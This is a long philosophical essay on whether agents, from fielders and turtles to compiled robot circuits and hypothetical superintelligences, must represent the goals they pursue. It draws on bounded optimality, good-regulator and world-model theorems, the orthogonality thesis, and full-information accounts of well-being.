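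Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes tested this in "Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?" (1996). They filmed skilled fielders running for balls from a machine 45 metres away, and found that the fielders ran at speeds that kept tan α increasing steadily. The fielders ran through the landing place just as the ball arrived instead of getting there early and waiting, which would be odd if they had known where it would land. In 2009, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren used virtual reality to change the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The fielders' movements matched Chapman's rule, not the theory that fielders predict the ball's path.

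Human fielders presumably also want to catch the ball, so they represent the goal but not the landing place. A robot that only followed the rule would represent neither, but it would still catch balls on windy days, or on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. Ascribing to it the goal of catching balls would be useful, because we could then predict where it will end up in conditions that nobody has tried.

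So an agent can reliably pursue a goal that it does not represent. However, a robot with a few kilobytes of memory could store a description as short as "catch the ball". The robot doesn't represent this goal because it doesn't need to, not because the goal is too complex.

### Fitness

Biologists often say that animals behave so as to maximise their fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring they can expect to have. Few if any animals other than humans can think about fitness. It is easy to define, but a great many details affect it. For a small bird, they include which berries are safe, when to migrate and how many eggs to lay.

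In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent with the goal of fitness from treating natural selection as an agent that chooses between traits. He thinks the first is justified only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved to serve the same overall goal. Some genes threaten this unity. For example, some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that they can pass to more than 90% of their offspring, instead of the usual half, although it can make males with two copies sterile.

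An animal with unity of purpose may still not pursue fitness in all circumstances. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally the sea. Near a brightly lit hotel, they may crawl inland and die. Crawling towards the light serves their fitness only when the brightest light comes from the sea.

Populations can adapt even if individuals can't. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert reported in 2016 that ermine moths collected as larvae from places with bright skies were less likely to fly to a lamp than those from places with dark skies, though all were raised in the same conditions. So natural selection, which doesn't represent fitness either, keeps adjusting behaviour to increase fitness as the environment changes. This supports Okasha's second way of talking.

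### Goals that disappear before the machine runs

Engineers have deliberately built machines that serve goals they do not represent. In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed a method for designing robots that could react quickly. "Goals as Parallel Program Specifications" (1988) describes Kaelbling's system Gapps, in which a designer writes a goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. A compiler applies the rules in advance and produces a circuit that links the robot's inputs and internal state directly to its actions.

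Suppose the goal is to deliver a parcel to an office. The compiler might turn this into three instructions: if the robot is at the office with the parcel, put it down; if it has the parcel but is somewhere else, move towards the office; otherwise, get the parcel. The finished circuit tests these conditions many times a second, but no part of it represents "the parcel is in the office". The goal appears in the machine's behaviour, as the aim of getting the queen out early does in Dennett's chess program, but here someone wrote the goal down for the compiler.

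Rosenschein and Kaelbling could still describe what such a machine knows. On their definition, a machine in a given internal state carries the information that the door is open if the door is always open when the machine is in that state. This depends on how the machine is connected to the world, and does not require the machine to contain a sentence about doors.

Compiling a goal into a circuit rarely saves memory. A circuit that covers every situation can be much larger than the original goal, but designers accept the extra size because the circuit reacts faster. Benthall's explanation for why an agent might lack a desire, that the goal is too complex to store, is therefore wrong for these machines.

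### Judging a program from outside

A designer can also choose a program by its results, without deriving it from the goal. Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this is the right standard for machines with limited time. They object that perfect rationality, the usual standard, requires actions that no real program could choose in time. A chess program that always found the right move might take 10^50 times too long.

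They begin with what the agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". They take a machine M and the set of programs it can run. A program running on M in an environment E produces a sequence of events, and a utility function U scores that sequence. The program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run would score higher.

Their main example is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose it has a fast method of reading addresses, which takes one second and is right 80% of the time, and a slow one, which takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time. Half of the letters must go into a bin after two seconds and the rest after five. The fast method alone sorts 80% of letters correctly. The slow method alone finishes in time for only half of them and sorts 47.5% correctly. Running the fast method first, then the slow one if there is time, sorts 0.5 × 80%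 + 0.5 × 95% = 87.5% correctly. The best program therefore runs the two methods in that order, and it contains no utility function.

Because U is outside the program, it can be far too complex for the machine to store. If M can run only finitely many programs, one of them scores at least as high as the rest, whatever U is, and it may score very well. For example, twenty yes-or-no attributes give 2^20 outcomes, or about 1.05 million, and an arbitrary ranking of them takes about 2.4 megabytes to describe. A one-megabyte agent can divide the ranking into 128 equal bands and store the band of each outcome, using seven bits per outcome, or about 0.9 megabytes in total. Given two outcomes, it picks the one in the higher band, or guesses if they share a band. Two outcomes chosen at random share a band about 0.8% of the time, and half of the guesses are right, so the agent chooses correctly in about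 99.6% of cases.

This is the best support so far for the positive half of Benthall's argument. The agent can't represent the full ranking but serves it almost perfectly, and an observer who watched a few hundred choices might well see no mistakes. Still, the agent does have a desire in Benthall's sense, the coarser ranking into 128 bands, which explains both its successes and its mistakes.

A limited agent may achieve a goal better by pursuing a different one. In "Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness" (2010), Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis separate the designer's goal from the reward the agent tries to maximise. For an agent without limits, no reward would work better than the designer's goal itself. Sorg and colleagues tested agents with several kinds of limits, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and found that a different reward often achieved the designer's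 goal better.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of ten squares. Food appears at one end, and whenever the robot eats it, more appears at the other end. The designer wants the robot to eat as often as possible. If the robot can plan only two moves ahead and values only food, most of its plans look equally good, so it wanders at random until it comes within two squares of the food. It takes 51 moves per meal on average. If it also gets a small reward for entering squares it hasn't visited recently, it walks straight from one end to the other and eats every nine moves. A robot that could plan nine moves ahead would do just as well without the extra reward.

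The second robot desires food and variety, but its behaviour serves the designer's goal better than that of the robot that desires only food. So even when a limited agent does represent a goal, that goal may differ from the one it was built to serve, although both goals are again short in this example.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

A well-known theorem seems to imply that an agent can't succeed without representing a good deal, though these examples might suggest otherwise. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator that responds to a system to control the outcome. They call the regulation successful if the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much the outcomes vary, is as low as possible.

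If a regulator's responses to the same state of the system sometimes lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. For example, if two outcomes occur 60% and 40% of the time, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and shifting to 70% and 30% reduces it to 0.88. So an optimal regulator's responses to any given state must all lead to the same outcome. Any variation in those responses is pointless, and the simplest optimal regulator gives one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states. They add that other optimal regulators need not be models, but are unnecessarily complex.

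Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that copied the system's state as its output would count, and so would one that responded to every state in the same way. The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state directly, so the regulator does not need to reconstruct it.

The theorem is even less informative about goals. A heating system that keeps a room at exactly 5 degrees produces as little variation as one that keeps it at exactly 20. The definition of success doesn't include the desired temperature, so the theorem can't show that the regulator represents that temperature.

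Wentworth proves a different result, in which the regulator does have to store a model. It gets information at two different times and must decide what to remember from the first. It is like a cook who visits the market in the morning but won't know what the guests want until the evening. If the guests might order anything, the cook has to remember every fact about the market that could matter to some order. Wentworth shows that if the regulator stores no more than it needs, makes optimal decisions and faces a varied enough range of possible tasks, what it stores is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states of the system, given the early information. The cook doesn't have to know in advance what anyone will want, because the guests supply the goal when they order.

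*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts with an observer who chooses a "good set", the states of the agent and its environment that count as success. If the agent can keep the combined system in that set indefinitely, the observer can always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This holds for every good regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial.

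Their example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state. The good set can still be as complicated as the observer likes. If the environment stays in that set while the doorstop is there, the theorem allows the observer to interpret the doorstop as wanting the environment to be in the set and always believing that it is. Virgo and colleagues don't think we should take this interpretation seriously, because none of its complexity depends on what the doorstop does. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with each new clue. Benthall's definition of an empirical goal has no condition that distinguishes the two.

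### What an agent that can pursue many goals must know

A much stronger result, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. The environment has finitely many states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other.

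The agent is given a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The goal's depth n is the largest number of steps in any of its sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can estimate each probability P with an error of at most

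√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent can instead handle goals of depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.007.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3. We ask the agent to press it ten times and let it choose in advance what counts as success: the gate opens at most r times, or more than r times. If r is 2, the chances are 38% and 62%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 2". If r is 3, they are 65% and 35%, so it chooses "at most 3". We can infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More presses narrow the range. An imperfect agent might switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

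Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

Later work makes the result more general. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that sometimes act at random or can't see the whole state, and requires competence at far fewer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on every composite goal, but that doing well on a subset shows that part of its model is accurate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, limits the average failure instead of the worst,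 and shows that agents with incomplete information also need something like a memory for beliefs. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

An agent with only one goal needs to know much less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a policy that is optimal for a single reward function in an environment with n states and m actions. There are m^n possible policies, and if we start with no information about the environment, each is equally likely to be the best. Learning which one is best therefore gives us exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 39,600 separate probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that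 if an agent pursues only goals it must achieve in a single step, its policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

These theorems rule out a very simple agent that can do almost anything in a complicated world. They do not show that an agent must represent its goals, because in the proof by Richens and colleagues the agent receives each goal as an input. The theorems show that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the world, but Richens and colleagues note that the agent may not use that information to plan. The fielding robot is consistent with these theorems because it can do only one thing.

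### Changing the environment

We can test whether an agent pursues a goal by changing its environment and seeing whether its behaviour still serves that goal. Raking the beach, perturbing the ball and lighting the shore are all versions of this test. The fielding robot passes the test for catching balls. The turtle fails it for fitness, at least where there are bright lights, and the ant fails it for tracing a particular path.

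The same idea leads to a limit on what simple agents can pursue. Richens and colleagues note that one can fully determine an agent's reward function from its optimal behaviour only by knowing what it would do in several environments. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, each labelled with an outcome, and has no other information. If it picks the higher-ranked outcome for every possible pair, then a short program can recover the whole ranking by running the agent's policy on each pair in turn. So

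K(ranking) ≤ K(π) + c.

This is the earlier bound without K(μ). So for almost every ranking of a million outcomes, no one-megabyte agent can pass the test, although the agent with 128 bands comes close. The same reasoning applies to slow functions. If an agent could quickly choose the better of any two outcomes according to the iterated hash, its policy would be the shortcut we assumed doesn't exist.

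An agent that consults a ranking printed in a book serves its goal only until someone changes the book. So an agent can serve a goal that is too complex for it to store only while the environment supplies the missing information. If it serves the goal without that help, it contains the information itself, perhaps as a compiled circuit. It might still not represent the goal, but lack of storage capacity can't be the reason.

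One difficulty with the test is that a change can prevent an agent from achieving its goal without affecting what it wants. A blindfolded fielder misses the ball but still wants to catch it. Whoever applies the test therefore has to decide which changes are fair, and that requires some idea of what the agent can perceive and do. An agent can also pass the test without representing the goal, as the fielding robot does. But passing may show that the agent represents something about the world. According to an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

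We can apply the test to Benthall's suggestion that the logic behind a compassionate AI might belong to the whole system of agent and environment. Suppose such an AI moves through a city and gives each person it meets whatever they seem to need most. As in the heating example, nearly all the complexity of the ranking its behaviour maximises would come from the people. If other people replaced them, the AI would serve the newcomers in the same way, and its behaviour would no longer maximise the original ranking. Giving the people it meets what they need is a short goal, and the AI could have it as a desire or, like the fielding robot, just follow rules that serve it.

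Benthall is right that the long ranking belongs to the AI and the city together, since both are needed to determine it. But the ant and the beach together determine the ant's path in the same way. If we say the AI has the long ranking as its goal because it acts as if it did, we must also say the ant wanted to make every turn it made.

We can also keep the environment and change the agent. If someone replaces the doorstop with a brick, the door stays open and the same complicated events follow in the building. We could also replace the AI that carries messages between the three people in the house who want different temperatures. If they still settle on 19 degrees with a different messenger, the choice of temperature was theirs. If they now settle on 21, the first messenger influenced the result, perhaps by the order in which it delivered the messages.

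Both versions of the test assume that we know where the agent ends and its environment begins. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who acts on a separate world through a fixed set of actions and observations, with Emmy, who is part of the world she reasons about. For an agent like Emmy, we partly choose where to draw the boundary. If we count the book as part of the agent that consults it, the agent has more than enough room for the ranking. Replacing the book would then change the agent, and the ranking could be its desire after all.

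## How do an agent's possible goals change as its capacity grows?

Counting the book as part of the agent gives it room for a larger goal without changing anything in the world. An agent can also gain room by growing. With another two megabytes of memory, the one-megabyte agent could copy the ranking and consult its own copy, so replacing the book would no longer change what it pursued. Growth can therefore let an agent represent a goal that it could not represent before. But growth might also change the agent's existing goals, and it is unclear whether a goal it could hold only after growing is in any sense its goal now.

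### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

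Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complex motivations. Also, an agent may not really have a motivation unless it is connected to how the agent makes decisions, which takes processing power. This second exception resembles Benthall's requirement that an agent's planner use the agent's desires.

Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He excludes any goal so complex that it cripples the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or one that takes the agent twenty years to check. The thesis covers only goals "of feasible complexity", and which goals are feasible depends on the agent.

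Armstrong thinks he only has to show that highly intelligent agents could have any feasible goal, because one can always make an agent stupider. That argument works only if the stupider agent keeps its memory. A machine with three megabytes of memory could store an arbitrary ranking of a million outcomes and pick the better of any two, even if it could not plan, while a brilliant planner with one megabyte could not store the ranking. The limit on a goal's length is therefore a limit on memory, which is only loosely related to intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

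To show that such agents could exist, Armstrong imagines a designer with unlimited resources who wants to achieve some goal and builds the best agent for it that could exist in our world. That agent would serve the goal well but might not represent it. For example, the best small agent for an arbitrary ranking might be one that sorts outcomes into 128 bands. Armstrong can accept this, because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions.

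An agent's design can rule out a simple goal however much capacity the agent has. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has unlimited computing power, but a reader of *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, pointed out that AIXI can only maximise functions of what it senses. It could want to see paperclips, but it could not want paperclips to exist where it would never see them.

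### As tractable as the goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the exception for difficulty part of the thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out this version, in which agents are as tractable as their goals. A goal is "tractable" here if someone could work out how to achieve it, which is a looser meaning than in complexity theory. The weak form of the thesis is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be any more complicated or inefficient than the goal requires.

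As a test, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. If the strong form is right, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well as people who wanted the money.

Now suppose the aliens pay only when the SHA-512 hash of a digital description of the universe's quantum state is zero. SHA-512 is a standard hash function with a 512-bit output. Nobody would know how to earn the money, so the thesis doesn't imply that any agent could be good at pursuing this goal. The goal takes only a sentence to state, but nobody can record the state of the universe. Even someone who could would need luck, since the hash would be zero only about once in 2^512 (roughly 10^154) attempts.

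An agent could easily store that sentence. Whether it would then want the hash to be zero depends on what counts as a desire. If a desire must give the agent reason to prefer some of its options to others, this doesn't count as one, because the agent knows of nothing that would make a zero more likely.

A reader raised a related objection with Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who rejects the strong form, asking why a limited agent's goals should have to be tractable when people often want things they can't achieve and sometimes plan to become more capable. Taylor gave the example of animals that can't do mathematics and so won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. The reader replied that her example was about understanding a goal, not working out how to achieve it. The reader was right to separate the two. An animal can't want an elegant proof because it can't understand one,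 but a mathematician can understand a theorem well enough to want to prove it, even if the proof is beyond her.

The aliens' offer also works for goals that are too long for an agent to store. If the aliens paid for outcomes near the top of an arbitrary ranking, they would have to explain the ranking, and a contractor with one megabyte couldn't store it all. The contractor could still earn most of the money by using the 128 bands. An agent of the same size that wanted high-ranked outcomes for their own sake could do equally well, but its goal would be the coarse ranking given by the bands.

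### What a larger agent can still want

A reader of Armstrong's draft proposed a weaker thesis, that if an agent with some goal is possible, then a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. The reader noted that if the world has infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many ways to rank them, while any language can express only countably many of these rankings. Almost every goal is therefore beyond every finite agent. The weaker thesis needs no exception for size because it covers only goals that some agent can have.

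The number of goals an agent can represent grows very quickly with its memory. There are fewer than 2^(m+1) programs of at most m bits, so each extra byte multiplies this limit by 256.

Even the weaker thesis has exceptions, because some goals are about the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong mentions an agent that wants to be much less efficient. His other example uses a theorem by Kurt Gödel, which implies that any consistent system of reasoning that includes arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. An agent might want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself couldn't prove, so becoming that version would prevent it from achieving its goal.

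The thesis is also only about which agents could exist. An agent might lose its goal while growing, even if a larger agent with that goal is possible. A separate comment on Armstrong's draft suggested that some goals might be unstable, so that the slightest drift would lead an agent away from them. Armstrong's designer supports only the claim that any combination of intelligence and motivation is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar distinction between this claim and the much stronger one that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation.

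### Reasons to keep a goal or drop it

Bostrom thinks that agents will usually try to keep their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. But he says an agent has reason to delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes a lot of resources that could serve its other goals, and the part is very unlikely ever to affect a decision. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function includes a huge table of how bad it would be to crush each species of orchid, and the robot works in a city with no orchids. It might delete the table and use the space for street maps. A robot with plenty of memory would have less reason to do this, so growth can make it easier to keep a complex goal.

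Taylor argues that intelligence and goals don't separate as neatly as this suggests. She takes the strong form of the thesis to imply that

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c,

where c is a constant. This treats the goal as a separate part that one could swap for another. But a goal that uses concepts the agent already has takes fewer extra bits to specify. A program that knows the rules of chess needs only a short instruction to want checkmate, while one that has never encountered chess also needs the rules. What matters for a growing agent is therefore K(U | M), the length of the shortest program that produces the utility function U when given M, everything the agent already stores. Two agents with the same free memory may be able to acquire quite different goals.

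This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. It is a weaker objection to the strong form, because shared concepts only make some combinations easier than the formula predicts, without making the others harder.

Taylor also argues that limited agents can't maximise expected utility in complicated environments, but that more intelligent agents tend to come closer to doing so because others can exploit inconsistent preferences. If so, a growing agent might gradually acquire a utility function rather than get better at maximising one it already had. Camara's theorems support the claim about limited agents. But Camara's greedy investor represents her goal, the square root of her total income, even though her choices don't maximise it. If her capacity grew, her choices could come closer to maximising it without the goal changing.

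Taylor also points out that beliefs and values can be traded for each other. Recall the walker who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 otherwise, so the expected utilities are 5 and 4. Now double the weight she gives to rain and halve all her utilities in rainy worlds. Her probability of rain becomes 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, and the expected utilities become

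- taking the umbrella: 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.125
- leaving it: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5

Both are the old values divided by 1.6. The same holds for any other act, so her choices can't show which description is right. Taylor reasons that beliefs certainly change as agents become more intelligent, so values probably do too if the two are interchangeable. She thinks this argument is weaker than the one about limited agents. It shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine how to separate beliefs from values, but an agent that stores its utilities separately from its probabilities can update one without changing the other.

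Her argument about concepts is harder to answer. An agent describes its goal using the concepts it has, and a more intelligent agent will have different ones. An alchemist who wants gold might recognise it as a heavy yellow metal that doesn't tarnish. After learning chemistry, he could conclude that he had wanted the element with 79 protons, or anything that passes his old tests. Every sample he has ever handled fits both descriptions or neither, but a new alloy might fit only one. Taylor doubts that any general method can translate old goals into new concepts without distorting them. Kosoy is more optimistic that an agent can keep a goal stated in its own concepts and learn later how they relate to physics. The alchemist could do that with either goal, but he would still have to choose one.

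### Do goals become more complex or simpler?

Nicolas Villarreal argues that goals must become more complex as intelligence grows, so a very intelligent agent can't have a very simple goal. In his view, a goal is a sign inside the agent, and the sign's meaning depends on how it relates to the agent's other signs. He imagines a program that has learned to find yellow cheese in the mazes of a video game. For a simple program, the goal is a shape and colour somewhere in the maze. A superintelligent version would know that the maze was part of a game and the game part of a larger world. If someone removed the yellow cheese, it might plan to build a virtual maze that contained some.

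A reader replied that the smarter program might just have a richer representation of the same goal. Described in an outside observer's terms, both programs may be seeking the cheese. This reply is good but limited. The simplest utility function that represents an agent's preferences can stay the same while the agent's own representation gets longer.

But the reply only covers outcomes that both programs can tell apart. Suppose an agent that can recognise ten yes-or-no attributes has a strict ranking of the 2^10 = 1,024 outcomes they define. It then learns to recognise ten more, so each old outcome becomes 1,024 new ones. Even if the agent never reverses an old preference, it can order the new outcomes within each old one in 1,024! ways. Specifying an order within every old outcome takes 1,024 × log2(1,024!), or about nine million bits. The old goal contains none of this information. The agent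 might fill the gap with a short rule, such as ignoring the new attributes, but its old preferences don't determine which rule to use.

Richard Ngo argues for the opposite trend. Intelligent agents find patterns that let them represent the world more compactly, and Ngo suggests that the same pressure toward compactness will simplify their goals. He thinks the simplest goals are those an agent can evaluate by dividing the world into small pieces and adding up the value of each piece. A superintelligent agent might then want to fill the universe with copies of some tiny pattern. He compares this to utilitarians who begin with many values, such as honesty and dignity, and end up caring only about total pleasure.

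Ngo presented this as a version of one of Yudkowsky's arguments, and did not necessarily endorse it. Yudkowsky guessed in reply that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny patterns. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if their goals turned out far more complicated than people's.

One reader objected that a more intelligent agent also represents more things. A mouse has no representation of calculus, so a mathematician's representation can't be a compressed version of the mouse's. Similarly, a dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a person's more complex than a dog's. Another reader asked why compression should change a goal, since its purpose is to preserve what it compresses. In terms of K, lossless compression can shorten the program for a utility function to K(U) bits and no further, and it leaves the function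 unchanged. To get a simpler function, the agent has to discard information.

Ngo answered that goals and concepts are not clearly separate, and that he notices himself trying to simplify his moral views much as he simplifies his beliefs. But evidence can reveal errors in a simplified belief and not in a simplified goal, so an agent that wants to keep its present goal has reason to resist simplifying it. The pressure to simplify seems most likely to affect agents that, like many people, are not sure exactly what they value.

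Competition might also favour some goals over others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but argues that it would be at a disadvantage. As its understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, whereas a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would not. This extra work may be small, because a large agent could translate its goal into the new concepts once and store the result. One reader also objected that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might defeat a few clever ones. The essay lists results that would count against its argument, such as capable models that keep exactly the goals they were trained for when their concepts change, but it reports no experiments.

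### The advice of a fully informed self

Most people have only a vague idea of what they want in the long run. One commenter on Armstrong's draft doubted that people have goals in the strict sense, and suggested that they might acquire them only through philosophy. Benthall's reflective goals, which an agent would settle on after revising its own goals, are meant for such agents. Philosophers of well-being have a similar idea.

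In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example in "Moral Realism" (1986) is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of him, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

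Lonnie-Plus is an adviser, and what he wants for himself may be quite different from what he wants for Lonnie, partly because he isn't dehydrated. His own goals might be far too complex for Lonnie to represent, but he can still give Lonnie short advice, such as "drink clear fluids." By contrast, a reflective goal in Benthall's sense is one that the agent itself would end up with, so the revised agent has to be able to represent it.

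But the adviser has to take in an enormous amount. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel argued that to judge a life, the adviser would need to know what living it is like as well as the facts about it. A woman who makes one important yes-or-no decision a year for thirty years has 2^30 possible lives, or about a billion. At eighty years each, living them all would take more than eighty billion years.

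More time and memory would not solve Sobel's problem, because some experiences depend on not having had others. Someone who grows up in an isolated religious community and knows little of other ways to live experiences that life differently from someone who remembers ten careers in the city. The adviser could live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before the next. But to compare them, she would have to recover all the memories at once, and Sobel doubted that any single point of view could adequately appreciate all the lives.

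Connie Rosati raised a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). No actual person could absorb all this information, so we would have to give the adviser much greater memory and imagination. Those changes, and the experiences, might also alter her character and what motivates her. Rosati questioned why the resulting person's preferences should have any authority over the original person. The same question applies to Christiano's simulated person, who spends centuries thinking about what is good.

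One reply is that the adviser rarely needs to know everything. Lonnie-Plus doesn't have to know what it is like to be a monk to recommend water over milk. This reply works well for small decisions, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to become a monk.

Another reply is to require only what David Lewis did in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with whatever one is evaluating. If "possible" means possible for the person as she is, Rosati's worry about a change of identity mostly disappears. But a person's good then again depends on her capacity, because two people with the same basic concerns might have different goods just because one of them can imagine more.

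Another possible reply is that people survive great changes. A woman of forty knows far more than she did at six and has different tastes, but she is the same person and would often have given her younger self good advice. This answers the objection about identity better than the one about authority, because the six-year-old who wanted to be an acrobat might reasonably complain that the adult no longer cares about acrobatics.

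Sobel himself later defended a role for idealisation in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009). He argued that information matters because it makes a person's preference respond to what an option is really like rather than to a mistaken idea of it. This justifies correcting Lonnie's belief about milk, but it gives no reason to prefer an adviser with new concerns to one with Lonnie's original concerns and better information.

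Joe Carlsmith takes up these problems in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). There are many ways to improve a person's knowledge and reasoning, and the resulting selves may disagree with one another. Some might be so vast and strange that the original person would see no reason to obey them. He thinks imagining such selves can still help guide people, but that people must in the end decide for themselves which ones to listen to.

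### Goals that an agent could hold only later

A goal that an agent could hold only after growing is not yet a desire in Benthall's sense, because the agent doesn't represent it. Whether it is the agent's goal in some weaker sense depends on where the goal would come from. Suppose the agent starts with contents A, grows and revises its goals by a procedure G, and takes in information I on the way, including the results of any chance events. Then

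K(later goal) ≤ K(A) + K(G) + K(I) + c.

If the agent only reflects, with more memory and time but no new information, K(I) is close to zero. Its later goal might take centuries to work out and may be very deep in Bennett's sense, but it can't have a much longer description than the agent and the procedure together. So if the procedure is short, a one-megabyte agent could never arrive at a typical ranking of a million outcomes just by thinking, however much memory we gave it.

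There is some reason to say that such a goal is already the agent's own, because it follows from what the agent contains, as a tacit belief follows from a core one, although nobody could derive it quickly. But it also depends on the procedure, and a different way of reflecting might lead to a different goal. The case for calling the goal the agent's own is strongest when the agent accepts the procedure now, for instance because it wants to do whatever it would approve of after thinking in that way. It then already has a desire that refers to the later goal.

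Suppose instead that the extra information comes from outside the agent. An agent that gains two megabytes of capacity and copies a ranking from a book would have copied a different ranking if it had used a different book. Nothing in the agent favoured that ranking beforehand, so it was not already the agent's goal.

Many human goals combine the two cases. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child and expects to love the child for its own sake, though she may not like children much when she decides. She may already want to become a person who loves someone in that way. Before the child is born, she has no preference for the cello over football, but if her daughter turns out to be passionate about the cello, she may come to want her daughter to get into a good orchestra, for the daughter's sake.
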